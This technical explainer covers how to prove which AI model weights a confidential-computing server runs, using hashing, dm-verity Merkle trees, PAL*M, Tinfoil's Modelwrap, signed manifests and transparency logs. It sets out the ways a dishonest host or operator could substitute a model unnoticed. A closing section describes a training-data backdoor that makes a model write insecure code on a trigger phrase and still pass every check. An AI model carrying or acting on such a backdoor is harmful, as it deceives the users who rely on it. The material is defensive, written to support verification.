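Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), part of the kernel since 2009, can measure weight files if an administrator sets a policy that covers them, such as a rule to measure every file that a certain user account reads. When a program opens a covered file, the kernel hashes the whole file before the program can read any of it. The kernel then adds the hash and the file's path to a log and extends register 10.

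With IMA, the inference server needs no hashing code of its own and can't misreport the contents of a file it opens. But a dishonest server could open the approved file, which puts the right hash in the log, and then fetch different weights over the network into memory. The honest-loader condition therefore still applies, though IMA helps to meet it because the same log can record which server program ran.

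A verifier also needs to know the measurement policy to interpret a missing log entry. One built-in policy measures files that the root account reads, so the log would omit weights that a server reads under an ordinary account.

IMA also logs a violation if one program opens a file for writing while another is reading it. But it detects only writers inside its own operating system, so a host that controls a virtual machine's disk can avoid detection by changing the data on the disk without opening the file.

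### The time-of-check gap

The *time-of-check gap* is the interval in which data can change between being checked and being used. A loader creates one if it hashes the weight file on disk and then reads the file again to load it. The host can observe both reads, so it can supply the approved bytes for the first and a different model for the second. The report will then contain the approved hash even though a different model was loaded, because the loader correctly hashed the bytes from the first read.

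An attacker wouldn't have to act quickly to change the file between the check and the load. On the machine that Chantasantitam and colleagues used, measuring a 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds, so the loader would read each part of the file again roughly half a minute after checking it.

The gap is also easy to miss in testing. Linux keeps recently read files in spare memory, so the second read often returns the bytes that the loader has just hashed. When memory runs short, the kernel discards some of those bytes and has to read them from the disk again. This is more likely with a model that nearly fills the machine's memory.

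To close the gap, the loader reads the file once into protected memory, hashes that copy and loads the model from the same copy. The host can still change the file on disk, but the loader doesn't read it again. This method relies on a confidential virtual machine's memory protection. On a server with only a TPM, a hostile hypervisor could alter the copy in memory after the loader hashes it.

A loader can hash a model without holding all of it in memory at once, because SHA-256 processes its input in order. The loader can read one piece, add it to a running hash, send that same piece to the accelerator and move on to the next. The hash is finished only after the last piece, when all the weights are already in place, so the server must not answer requests until the loader has recorded the hash.

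*Memory mapping* can reopen the gap. A program that maps a file can treat it as if it were in memory, while the operating system fetches each part from disk on demand and may later discard it and fetch it again. Some inference programs load weights this way to save memory. If part of the file is fetched again after it has been hashed, the host may be able to supply different bytes, even though the code appears to have hashed memory.

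### PAL*M: an attestation for each answer

A hash recorded at load time identifies a model but doesn't connect it to any particular answer. PAL*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, makes that connection. It runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine attached to an Nvidia H100 GPU with its own memory protection and attestation.

For a single inference, the claim to prove is

r = M(T(q))

where q is the customer's query, T the tokeniser, M the model and r the response. The evidence consists of four hashes and a token from the GPU:

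h(q), h(M), h(T), h(r), GPU token

The tokeniser is on the list because changing how it splits text changes the answers the same weights produce. The GPU token is a signed statement of the GPU's firmware and settings. For a chat session, the evidence also includes a hash of the conversation so far, since earlier messages affect each new answer.

The list has no separate entry for settings such as temperature, so a verifier who cares about those would have to find them in the measured image or elsewhere in the evidence.

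The protocol runs in this order:

1. Somebody requests an operation and sends a challenge value. The host saves any inputs to its untrusted disk.
2. The protected machine reads what it needs into its own memory, including the model, and hashes it there.
3. It runs the model and hashes the response.
4. It puts the name of the operation, the challenge and all the hashes into REPORTDATA and requests a quote.

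The person who requests the operation does not have to be the one who checks the evidence. A provider could run an inference itself and later show the quote to a regulator, who would not have to see the weights. The provider could also run the same prompt many times and present only the most flattering result. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish nonces with an expiry time, or accept evidence only for whole sessions.

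Quantisation has a separate attestation, which contains hashes of the original weights, the quantised weights and the method. An honest provider can therefore serve an 8-bit copy whose hash the developer never published and show which original it came from. For Llama-3.1-8B, this attestation added 39 seconds to a job that took about 13 minutes.

### Data too large for memory

PAL*M also covers training, where the dataset is often too large to hold in protected memory, so the program hashes each record as it reads it from disk. It reads the records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would change with that order. PAL*M therefore multiplies the individual hashes together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order.

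With a toy prime of 101 and three records whose hashes are 5, 7 and 11, the product is 385, which is 82 modulo 101. If the host replaces the second record with one whose hash is 9, the product is 495, which is 91 modulo 101. The program hashes each record together with its position, so the host can't pass off one record as another.

The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime and takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record. In a test that trained the small model GPT-2, the checks took 5.6% of the total time, compared with 0.014% when the dataset fitted in memory. The technique requires the program to read every record exactly once. Chantasantitam and colleagues say it could also cover weights that stay on disk, though their prototype assumes that the weights fit in the GPU's memory.

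### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The simulated attacker controls the network, the disk and the hypervisor. Among other things, the tool confirmed that a verifier accepts a quote only if:

- the virtual machine really started from the image named in the quote
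- the inputs really entered protected memory
- the output came from running the stated operation on those inputs
- the quoting enclave signed the quote after checking the underlying report.

This held in four versions of the protocol, which covered datasets in memory or on disk and public or private outputs. For datasets on disk, one step, showing that two different sets of records can't give the same product, needed a separate proof by hand.

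The proof covers the protocol's design, so a bug in the prototype's Python code could still break the real system. It assumes that hash functions are perfect and that the software in the protected machine is trustworthy, so it takes the honest-loader condition as given. It represents running the AI model as an abstract function that always returns the right answer. It also treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit and does not model an attempt to reassign the GPU.

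The threat model excludes denial of service, physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU, and side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use. Side channels can threaten integrity as well as secrecy, because an attacker who extracts a signing key can forge quotes for any model.

### What it costs

The evaluation ran each job with and without PAL*M on the same protected machine, so the difference in times excludes any overhead from TDX itself.

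| Model | One prompt, without and with attestation | Of which hashing | 50-prompt session, without and with attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (15 GB) | 14.5 s and 43.3 s | 27.2 s | 227.0 s and 256.2 s |
| Gemma-3-4B (8 GB) | 22.1 s and 40.6 s | 16.3 s | 471.2 s and 489.7 s |
| Phi-4-Mini (7.15 GB) | 13.4 s and 29.9 s | 14.6 s | 232.7 s and 249.4 s |

Nearly all of the extra time is spent hashing the model. For Llama, producing the Intel and Nvidia evidence took less than a second. A single attested prompt took three times as long as an ordinary one, but the session of 50 prompts took 13% longer because the machine hashed the weights once for the whole session.

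Chantasantitam and colleagues report the session's overhead as 11.39% because they divide the extra time by the total time, not the original time. In their abstract, they claim an overhead of less than 11% for common operations, slightly below this figure.

At Llama's rate of about 0.55 gigabytes per second, hashing the 140-gigabyte model from the first section would take a little over four minutes, and hashing the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2 would take about 17 minutes. A faster implementation could cut these times, for example by hashing parts of the weights on several processor cores at once, but hashing would still be too slow for any service to repeat for every question.

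### Hashing once at start-up

A server normally keeps its model in memory for many requests, so it can hash the weights once and reuse the result. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, do this in a system that lets several parties put questions to a language model about private data that they don't want to show each other. (Duddu also worked on PAL\*M.)

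At start-up, the machine hashes the copy of the weights in protected memory and signs a statement containing the hash. For each answer, it signs a hash of the system prompt, the inputs, the output and the start-up statement.

The start-up hash took 58 to 65 seconds for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on the same types of processor and GPU as in the earlier tests. That is about twice as long as for Llama-3.1-8B. These times seem to include a second, 8-billion-parameter model that screens the answers for leaks, so the two results probably don't conflict.

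After that, producing the evidence for each answer takes very little time. With a fresh hardware quote every time, measurement and attestation added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time in one of the three applications. Duddu and He reduced this to 0.003% to 0.005% by having the program create a signing key in protected memory. The hardware attests that key once, and the program signs everything else with it.

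If hashing takes T seconds and the server answers n requests before it next loads a model, the hashing time averages T ÷ n seconds per request. When T is 27, that is about half a second per request over 50 requests and 2.7 milliseconds over 10,000. Hashing still delays start-up, which matters most to a provider that often switches models or starts extra servers when demand rises.

A hash can be reused only if the weights have not changed since start-up. Protected memory stops the host from changing the weights stored in it, and a later section covers the copy in the accelerator's memory. The measured software can still change the model, however. Many inference servers can load a new model while running, or attach an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that alters a model's behaviour. Duddu and He include their adapter in the start-up hash. A server that accepts new adapters later must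 hash each one and add the hash to the record before using the adapter, or its reports will still identify a model that it no longer runs.

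## How can the weights be fixed at boot, before they are read?

A machine can identify a model in an attestation report before reading its weights. The operator can compute a hash of the weights in advance and include it in the settings that the machine measures at boot. The machine also measures the software that rejects any data that doesn't match the hash. A report signed a second after boot then identifies the model, even if the server needs another minute to load it.

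The boot record has to cover both the expected hash and the software that enforces it. Without the software in the record, the machine could run code that skips the hash check and loads anything, and without the hash, the host could give the software a different one to enforce. Tinfoil argues that when the record covers both, attestation at boot gives a guarantee about data the machine reads later.

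When the hash is fixed at boot, a server gets an error if it tries to read the wrong file, whereas load-time hashing only detects the swap. Customers still need to check the report, because a dishonest host could start a machine with a different hash or without enforcement.

### Merkle trees

An ordinary hash of a 140-gigabyte file is awkward to enforce, because the machine can't reject any part of the file until it has hashed the last byte.

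A Merkle tree lets a machine check each piece of a file separately against a single short value, the root hash. The builder cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until only the root hash remains.

The toy rule for extending a register can also build a small tree. It combines two hashes by multiplying the first by 3, adding the second and keeping the last two digits. Suppose a file has four blocks, with hashes 17, 42, 58 and 61.

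- Left pair: 3 × 17 + 42 = 93.
- Right pair: 3 × 58 + 61 = 235, which leaves 35.
- Root: 3 × 93 + 35 = 314, which leaves 14.

To check the third block, a program needs the block, its neighbour's hash (61) and the left pair's hash (93). If an altered block hashes to 59, the right pair's hash comes to 38 and the root to 17. The program rejects the block because 17 doesn't match the expected root, and it does so without reading the other three blocks.

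The two extra numbers can come from an untrusted disk. Under the toy rule, an attacker could bring the root back to 14 by changing the neighbour's hash from 61 to 58. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement that restores the root.

### The tree for a 140-gigabyte model

On Linux, dm-verity does the checking. It sits between the file system and the disk it protects, and handles every read. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes a tree in which each node combines up to 128 hashes. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fill a 4,096-byte block.

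For 140 gigabytes of weights, the numbers are as follows:

| Level | What the blocks contain | Number of 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4. (Each hash also includes a *salt*, a fixed string that dm-verity adds to the input.) The four levels of hash blocks take up 1.1 gigabytes, or about 0.8% of the size of the weights. This share hardly changes with the size of the model, because each level is about 1/128 the size of the one below:

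1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127 ≈ 0.79%

Tinfoil also reports about 0.8% for each model it tested. Its post introduces Merkle trees with hashed pairs, but its performance figures are for a tree with 128 hashes per node, as in the kernel documentation. A tree of pairs would need 26 levels for this model and about twice as much storage.

### Tracing one altered block

Suppose the host changes a single bit in data block 12,345,678, about 50.6 gigabytes into the disk. (The numbering of blocks and entries starts at 0.)

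1. The inference server asks for that part of the weight file.
2. dm-verity fetches the block into protected memory and hashes it.
3. It compares the result with entry 78 of level 1 block 96,450, which holds the expected hash.
4. The two differ, so the read fails. The server receives an input/output error and never sees the altered data.

The host also controls the disk that stores the tree, so it can rewrite entry 78 to match. But then the level 1 block no longer matches entry 66 of level 2 block 753. If the host fixes that entry, the mismatch moves to entry 113 of level 3 block 5, and then to entry 5 of the top block. Once the host has rewritten all four levels, the top block's hash no longer equals the root hash. dm-verity took the root hash from the measured settings, not from the disk, so the host can replace it only by changing the measurements that a verifier sees.

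A fine-tuned copy with the same name and size would usually fail much sooner, because fine-tuning all of a model's weights changes nearly every block. If only a few blocks differ, loading continues until the server reads one of them. dm-verity doesn't scan the disk in advance, so a machine with a damaged disk can produce a valid report and then fail to load its model.

On average, dm-verity does less work per block than in the trace, because it keeps hash blocks in memory after checking them, and one level 1 block covers half a megabyte of weights. Reading the whole model in order requires about 34.4 million hashes, less than 1% more than the number of data blocks.

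The check also closes the time-of-check gap for data on the disk, because dm-verity checks a block again whenever Linux drops it from memory and rereads it. An inference server can therefore safely memory-map its weight files, though the operating system will normally kill the server if a block fails the check.

Two optional dm-verity settings weaken this protection. `ignore_corruption` logs a bad block but still passes it to the program. `check_at_most_once` checks each data block only on the first read, so it misses changes made while the system is running, according to the Linux kernel documentation. A hostile host could supply the right block the first time and a different one later. Anyone who reviews the measured software should therefore check whether it starts dm-verity and with which settings.

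### How Modelwrap links the weights to the report

Tinfoil's Modelwrap applies this method to models from Hugging Face, where many developers publish open weights. The operator names a model and an exact revision. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums, arranges them in a fixed layout and writes them to an image in EROFS, a read-only Linux file system. It then builds the Merkle tree over the whole image, so the root hash covers the tokeniser and configuration files as well as the weights.

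Tinfoil's documentation describes how a machine connects that root hash to its attestation report:

1. The launch evidence covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, initial disk image and kernel command line.
2. The command line contains the SHA-256 hash of a file called `tinfoil-config.yml`.
3. As the machine boots, it checks that the copy of this file on disk matches the hash.
4. The file contains the root hash of the model's disk. The machine mounts the disk read-only and gives the root hash to dm-verity.
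5. dm-verity checks every block that the inference server reads.

The company's earlier blog post gives a shorter version, in which the root hash goes directly on the command line, with no separate hash of a configuration file. The same post tells customers with private models that the root hash goes into their configuration, so the shorter version is probably a simplification. Either way, changing one bit of the weights requires a new root hash and therefore a new command line.

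But because of the extra step, a verifier can't read the root hash directly from the command line. She needs a copy of the configuration file. She hashes the file, confirms that the measured command line contains that hash, and then reads the root hash from the file. She also has to trust the boot software that compares the file with the command line, because a faulty comparison would let the host supply a different file.

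The configuration file also lists the containers (packaged programs) that the machine will run and the command that starts the inference server, so the same measurement covers them too.

On Intel machines, the launch measurement alone may not identify the model. In dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in confidential virtual machines, the kernel command line goes into the run-time register RTMR2, according to a security audit by zkSecurity (2025). The launch measurement, MRTD, covers only the early firmware. A verifier who checked MRTD but ignored RTMR2 would therefore miss a change to the root hash on the command line.

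Engineers used dm-verity this way for operating systems long before Modelwrap. Tinfoil notes that Android has used it since 2013 to protect the system partition. dstack puts its root file system's hash on the measured command line, and Cocoon's *TDX and Guest Images* describes the same arrangement for machines that run Cocoon workloads. As an alternative, Microsoft describes building the hash into the initial disk image. *init*, a July 2026 proposal for the Linux kernel, would extend the idea to file systems stored as ordinary files. It would pin a file's hash at boot and use a related component, fs-verity, to check later reads.

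Like an operating system's files, model weights suit the method because they are large and the server only needs to read them. Anything that writes to its own disk, such as a database, would need a different kind of protection.

### Settings that the host must not supply

The hash area of a disk prepared for dm-verity usually begins with a header that gives the block size, salt and other settings. The kernel component doesn't read this header. A separate program normally does, and according to the kernel documentation, that program is expected to verify it. If an untrusted host controls the disk, it can also change the header.

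Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the documentation for a July release of the software, describes how the machine avoids using the header that Modelwrap still writes to the disk. The machine fixes the hash function as SHA-256 and both block sizes as 4,096 bytes. It derives the salt from the model's name and revision, which appear in the measured configuration, and takes the data size from the same configuration.

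Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example of these settings. Its entry for Gemma 4 31B consists of the root hash, the length of the data in bytes (62,578,683,904) and an identifier. The length equals exactly 15,277,999 blocks of 4,096 bytes, and is about what one would expect from 31 billion parameters at two bytes each.

### What it costs

Tinfoil has published build times for three models:

| Model | Size | Time to build the image and tree | Average rate |
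|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

At the rates for the two larger models, a 140-gigabyte model would take a little over three minutes. The operator spends this time once per revision, however many servers later use the image.

Dm-verity slows every load. In Tinfoil's tests on fast NVMe drives, reading all of a model's files took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it, so a load that normally took 30 seconds would take about 54. The tests used a *cold cache*, meaning that none of the data was already in memory. The relative slowdown should be smaller on slower drives, because the processor can do more of the hashing while it waits for data.

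Like load-time hashing, dm-verity delays start-up but not the model's answers, because it does nothing after the server has copied the weights to the GPU.

These are the vendor's own figures, and nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of Modelwrap. The storage overhead is easy to confirm by arithmetic, but the loading time depends on the drive, the processor and the kernel version.

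The Linux kernel patch *dm-verity* (Biggers, 2025) makes dm-verity hash two data blocks at a time on processors that support it. Cold-cache reads became roughly 35% faster, though Biggers cautions that the figure is hard to measure because it varies so much between runs. The patch does not change how hash blocks are handled because there are so few of them.

Tinfoil says that it plans to adopt this improvement and that Linux 6.19 includes it. If the full gain carried over to Tinfoil's machines, the 54 seconds would fall to about 40, a third longer than without verification. But Biggers compared two versions of dm-verity, not a verified disk with an unverified one, so his result doesn't confirm the 80% figure.

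### Building the weights into the machine image

An operator could instead make the weights part of the virtual machine's image. There are two ways to do this, with very different overheads.

If the weights go into the machine's initial memory, the processor or its firmware has to measure them before the machine can start. This is slow even for images of moderate size, and it uses memory that could otherwise stay free until the machine needs the weights. The weights can also go into the image's root file system, which the machine reads from disk under dm-verity. This gives much the same security as Modelwrap, with one hash tree covering both the model and the other software.

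Tinfoil chose separate disks mainly for convenience. Suppose a provider serves ten models of 140 gigabytes each and has to patch its kernel. If the weights were in the images, it would have to rebuild and distribute all ten, or 1.4 terabytes in total. Separate disks let it rebuild one small image without changing the model disks.

Separate disks don't reduce the number of reference values. Each combination of system image and model still has its own command line, so the provider in this example needs ten new reference values after the patch, whichever method it uses.

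NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows the weights to be stored as encrypted files inside the image or on separate encrypted storage. The machine receives the keys only if its measurements are approved.

### Checking a signature once

Developers can also sign their model files so that users can check who published them. Google (2025) recommends verifying the signature whenever somebody uploads a model to a hub, selects it for deployment or uses it in another training run.

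A signature check at deployment would catch a file that an intruder had already altered. But Tinfoil points out that a malicious hypervisor can change the disk after the check, which is the time-of-check gap again.

As with a load-time hash, the server can close the gap by verifying the signature on the copy in protected memory from which it loads the model. The remaining difference is that a root hash matches one set of files, whereas a signature check may accept anything the developer has signed with the same key, including an older model or a smaller one from the same series.

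According to the Linux kernel documentation, dm-verity can require a valid signature on the root hash before it opens a disk, and then check every block against that hash. The boot record must still include the root hash to identify the model. If it included only the signing key, a verifier would know who had approved the model but not which model the machine was using.

### Data that arrives by another path

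dm-verity checks only what comes from the disk it protects. It can't make the inference server use that disk. The server could download another model over the network and load it from memory, while the approved weights sat on their verified disk unread. The attestation report would contain all the expected values.

The verifier has to know that the server loads its weights from the verified disk. We can call the risk that it loads them from elsewhere the *unverified-path problem*. It is the counterpart of the honest-loader condition.

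Tinfoil's configuration file specifies the model to mount and the model to load in separate entries, so the two can differ. One entry gives the root hash, which the machine uses to mount the model under a path containing the same hash. Another gives the command that starts the inference server, including the path of the model to load. If an operator changed that path to another folder and left the first entry alone, the machine would still mount the approved disk, but the server would load whatever was in the other folder.

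The command also sets the model name that the server shows to customers. The operator can set this name to "gemma-4-31b-it" no matter which model is running.

The machine measures the whole file, so anyone who reads the file can see such a change. But a customer who only searched it for the right root hash would find the hash and miss the change. She also has to check that the server's command uses the path containing that hash.

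The configuration can look right and still leave other ways in:

- A start-up script inside the container could download weights and load them in place of those named in the command.
- The inference server could accept new models or adapters while it is running.
- The server could read a model from writable storage. Tinfoil offers customers encrypted disks that keep their data between restarts, and its documentation says that their contents are not part of the attestation measurement.

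zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found examples of a similar problem with programs, though not with model weights. dstack machines measured a configuration file that listed the containers to run, but the file could refer to a container by a changeable tag such as "latest". Anyone with write access to the container registry could point that tag to a different program. At the next boot, the machine would fetch and run the new program and still produce a valid attestation, because the configuration file hadn't changed.

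The auditors recommended including the containers' hashes in the measurement, or at least rejecting any container that the file doesn't identify by hash. Phala Network agreed to document this as a requirement for production use. Tinfoil's example configuration identifies its container by hash.

zkSecurity also found that a malicious host could alter some of the settings that dstack passes to programs as environment variables. dstack encrypted these settings, but the host could obtain the public key and encrypt values of its own. The measured configuration limited which variables the host could set, but not their values. If an inference server took the location of its model from one of the permitted variables, the host could choose the model without changing any measurement. Phala Network expanded its security guide in response and planned a way to authenticate the settings.

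In a third finding, the auditors listed two configuration files that dstack didn't measure. Phala Network argued in its documentation that it didn't need to measure them. That depends on what each program does with the files, so a reviewer would have to look at the program too.

A reviewer looking for model substitution therefore has to trace the weights from the verified disk to the accelerator, checking the server's command, the container's start-up scripts, the environment variables it accepts, any writable storage, and whether it can load models while running. Some of this is easier with Modelwrap than with a custom loader, because dm-verity works without changes to the inference server. Tinfoil can run standard vLLM, a widely used open-source server, so reviewers don't have to examine a private modification.

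Operators can also shorten the review by limiting where the server can get other weights. The measured image can block outgoing connections, disable the loading of new models and provide no writable disk. The reviewer still has to check that the container doesn't include a second model. A small one would be easy to overlook, since containers for inference servers are often several gigabytes.

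## Where does the expected hash come from, and what does a match prove?

Tinfoil's example configuration for Gemma 4 31B contains a root hash that begins 0900ca6b. A machine can enforce that hash on every read, and a customer can find it in a signed report, but nothing in its 32 bytes shows that it came from Gemma. Someone has to publish that link, and the customer needs a reason to believe it. The operator's word isn't enough if the operator might swap the model.

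### Rebuilding a public model

If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the revision named in the operator's configuration, run the same packaging tool and compare the resulting root hash with the one in the attestation report.

This works only if the tool produces the same bytes every time. Two ordinary disk images of the same files can differ in timestamps, file order or a random identifier, and any difference changes the root hash. A new version of the file-system software may also arrange the data differently. Tinfoil therefore defines numbered *pack schemas*, each fixing the file layout and the tools, so the root hash depends only on the revision and the schema.

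The packer runs in a container with a fixed hash and fixed tool versions. It derives both the salt and the disk's identifier from the model's name and revision instead of choosing them at random. Tinfoil also lets users run the packer outside the container, but warns that the result then depends on the tools installed on their machine. A difference in those tools could be enough to make an honest rebuild fail to match.

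Copying the same files to a second repository changes the name, which changes the salt and the root hash. A root hash mismatch between two packages therefore doesn't prove that their weights differ.

Few customers will rebuild a large model themselves. Downloading Kimi K2's 554 gigabytes at one gigabit per second would take about 74 minutes, and packaging would take about 13 more. But one outsider can do it and publish the result for anyone who trusts them.

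A successful rebuild shows that the root hash came from a particular revision of a particular repository. The customer still has to check that the repository belongs to the developer, since anyone can upload a fine-tuned copy under a similar name. She also needs the exact revision, because a branch name such as "main" can point to different files later.

### Private weights

Outsiders can't rebuild a private model's package because they don't have the weights. The provider can still publish the model's root hash, and customers can check that it stays the same. Tinfoil describes this as a guarantee that users get the same model every time without seeing the weights.

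A matching hash is useful to a customer who has already tested the model. If a hospital evaluates a private model in March and finds the same hash in its attestation report in June, the March results still apply, provided that the server software and settings also match. If the hash has changed, the hospital has to ask why or test again, because correcting a typo in a configuration file and switching to a cheaper model both produce a hash that looks unrelated to the old one.

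The hospital can't judge a model's quality from a matching hash. If a provider serves a poor model from the first day, that model will always match the provider's own hash. The provider could also advertise a 400-billion-parameter model and publish the hash of a much smaller one. Tinfoil's configuration entries include the length of the data, which might expose this substitution, but the provider could pad the disk.

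### Signing a list of files

A developer can vouch for its own hashes by signing them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a foundation model is usually not the team that deploys it, so the deployers need a way to check what they received. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenSSF's common format for such signatures.

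The signer hashes every file in the model, including the configuration and tokeniser, and writes the file names and hashes into a list called a *manifest*. One signature covers the whole list. It goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. To verify a model, the user does the following:

1. She checks the signature and confirms that it comes from the identity she expects.
2. She hashes her own copy of each file.
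3. She compares those hashes with the signed list, and rejects the model if any of them differ.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that a signed IBM Granite model with about two billion parameters fails verification after one small file, `config.json`, is deleted, even though the weights are intact. Red Hat also explains that signing each file separately would be weaker, because somebody could combine new weights with an old tokeniser and both signatures would be valid.

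The format works with ordinary keys and certificates, and with *keyless* signing through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can still sign as its owner.

The user has to specify whose signature she expects, because a check that accepted any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. IBM, for example, tells users of its signed Granite models to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. It describes the feature as experimental.

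*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible. If a developer signs the model only at publication, an insider could alter the file between training and signing, and the signature would cover the altered version.

CoSAI also describes signatures on other kinds of claim, such as which data and process produced a model or how it scored on a benchmark. In each case the signature proves who made the claim, and the reader has to decide whether to believe them. If a claim turns out to be false, CoSAI's answer is to trust its author less in future.

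A verifier can't always use a signed manifest directly as a reference value for attestation. An OMS manifest lists hashes of individual files, while Modelwrap's root hash covers a whole disk image, so the two can't be compared. The verifier can check the signature on the downloaded files and then rebuild the image from them to get the root hash, or the developer can sign the root hash as well. A loader that hashes each file as it reads it could report the same values as the manifest.

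### What a public log adds

A signature doesn't reveal what else the signer has signed. Suppose an intruder takes over a developer's account, signs a backdoored model and sends it to a single customer. The signature is valid, and the developer may never find out.

A *transparency log* is a public record that accepts new entries and in which no one can change or remove old ones unnoticed. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for a widely used signing library, explains that keyless signing adds an entry to such a log. The user's software then requires proof that the entry is there. The log is a Merkle tree, so proving that one entry is among a billion takes about 30 hashes.

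The intruder now has to leave a public entry or fail the customer's check. A developer that watches the log for its own identity will see a signature it didn't make.

But the log's software doesn't examine the model, so it records a malicious one like any other. The developer may also fail to check the log, and customers may use the model before anyone notices a bad entry. A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different people, unless independent parties compare their copies.

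Tinfoil's inference service would record a model swap made by Tinfoil itself, but would not prevent it. Requests pass through a router, itself a protected machine, which compares each model server with the latest release of that model's code repository. Tinfoil records the expected measurements for each release in Sigstore's log. If the company released a configuration with another model's root hash, servers running it would match the new release and pass the router's check. The log would contain permanent evidence of the change, but a customer would have to read the configuration to notice it.

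### Reference values for firmware and boot software

An attestation report also contains measurements of the software beneath the model, and the expected values for these can be harder to get. On a physical server, the board's manufacturer supplies the main firmware, and other companies supply the drivers in add-in cards. Every update changes a hash, so one hardware model can have many valid combinations of hashes (Unmitigated Risk counted 72).

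If a supplier doesn't publish its hashes, an operator can record the measurements of a machine it believes to be clean and use them as reference values. A later match shows that the machine hasn't changed since the recording. If the firmware already contained an implant, the reference values include it.

Confidential virtual machines make this easier because the operator can build most of the measured software itself. When Tinfoil publishes a release, an automated workflow builds the machine's image, calculates the measurements the hardware should report, signs them and adds them to the log. The company says outsiders can rebuild the image byte for byte. It also uses a fixed version of the virtual firmware.

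These reference values cover only Tinfoil's own builds. A verifier depends on AMD, Intel and NVIDIA to say which versions of the processor and GPU firmware are acceptable. If a cloud company supplies the virtual firmware, customers depend on that company for the firmware's hash.

### Honest changes that break a match

A provider can serve the right model and still report a hash that the developer never published. It can also change the model's behaviour without changing the hash of the weights.

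| Change | Hash of the weight files | Could the answers change? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Changes | Yes |
| Sharding: dividing the same weights among a different number of files | Changes | Only through small rounding differences |
| File conversion: moving the same weights to another format | Changes | Not if the precision stays the same |
| Added adapter | Stays the same | Yes |
| New tokeniser | Stays the same | Yes |
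| New chat template: changing the text and markers placed around each message | Stays the same | Yes |

Sharding and conversion cause false alarms because a hash depends on the bytes of a file and their order. If a conversion program writes the same blocks of weights in a different order, the hash changes even though every weight keeps its value.

A more tolerant scheme would hash each *tensor* (a named block of weights) separately, in a standard order and number format. Sigstore's documentation mentions tensors as a possible unit for its manifests, but version 1.1.1 of the library supports only files and pieces of files.

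If a verifier checks only the weight files, the hash can match even when the adapter, tokeniser or template has changed. Modelwrap's root hash would change if the packaged files contained a new tokeniser or template, but not if the server loaded an adapter from elsewhere or its command replaced the packaged template with another.

CoSAI asks for a new signature whenever somebody retrains, fine-tunes or quantises a model. A company other than the developer often makes the quantised copy, so it's unclear who should sign. The developer could publish hashes for every version it endorses, but it can't anticipate every format. Users could trust the company that made the copy. Or a protected machine could do the conversion and attest the model's hashes before and after, as PAL\*M does.

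### What a manifest should include

A manifest that identifies the whole service, and not only the weights, would need to cover:

- every weight file, with its format and numerical precision
- every adapter, with its own hash
- the model's configuration, tokeniser and chat template
- any program code that comes with the model
- for a converted model, the hash of the original and the method of conversion
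- the inference server's container, start-up command and settings, and any fixed system prompt
- the expected measurements of the firmware, kernel and boot settings
- the signer, the date and the manifest that this one replaces.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes adding claims about how the developer made the model, including the versions of the training data and code, and the results of any malware scans. Each claim is attached to the hash of the file it describes, so that nobody can present a clean scan report for one file alongside a different file. The paper also proposes a checkpoint that allows, blocks or quarantines a model according to these claims, but doesn't report any tests of it.

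A manifest of hashes can be public even when the files it lists are secret. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the weights and scoring rubric private so that applicants can't tailor their applications to the model. When it adopts the policy, it signs and publishes the hashes of the model, rubric, prompt template and server software, and a transparency log preserves them.

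An outside auditor can check each evaluation against the published hashes. If the agency changed the rubric after reading the applications, the measurements would no longer match. Bicakci would prefer a regulator or standards body to keep the manifest, because an agency that maintains its own has a conflict of interest. The paper describes a design and doesn't report an implementation.

### An approved model can still be dangerous

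A match shows that a machine has the approved model. It doesn't show that anyone was right to approve it. **If the approved model contains a backdoor, it passes the check.**

Suppose an intruder poisons a developer's training data so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. The developer doesn't notice, signs the weights, and logs the signature. Outsiders rebuild the package and get the same root hash, and every server that runs the model produces a valid report with the expected value. All the checks have worked correctly, because nobody altered the model after the developer approved it.

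Tan and colleagues make the same point about integrity checks and add that static analysis can't reliably detect subtle backdoors. CoSAI also says that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness, so evidence about those has to come from testing.

### Tying a test result to a hash

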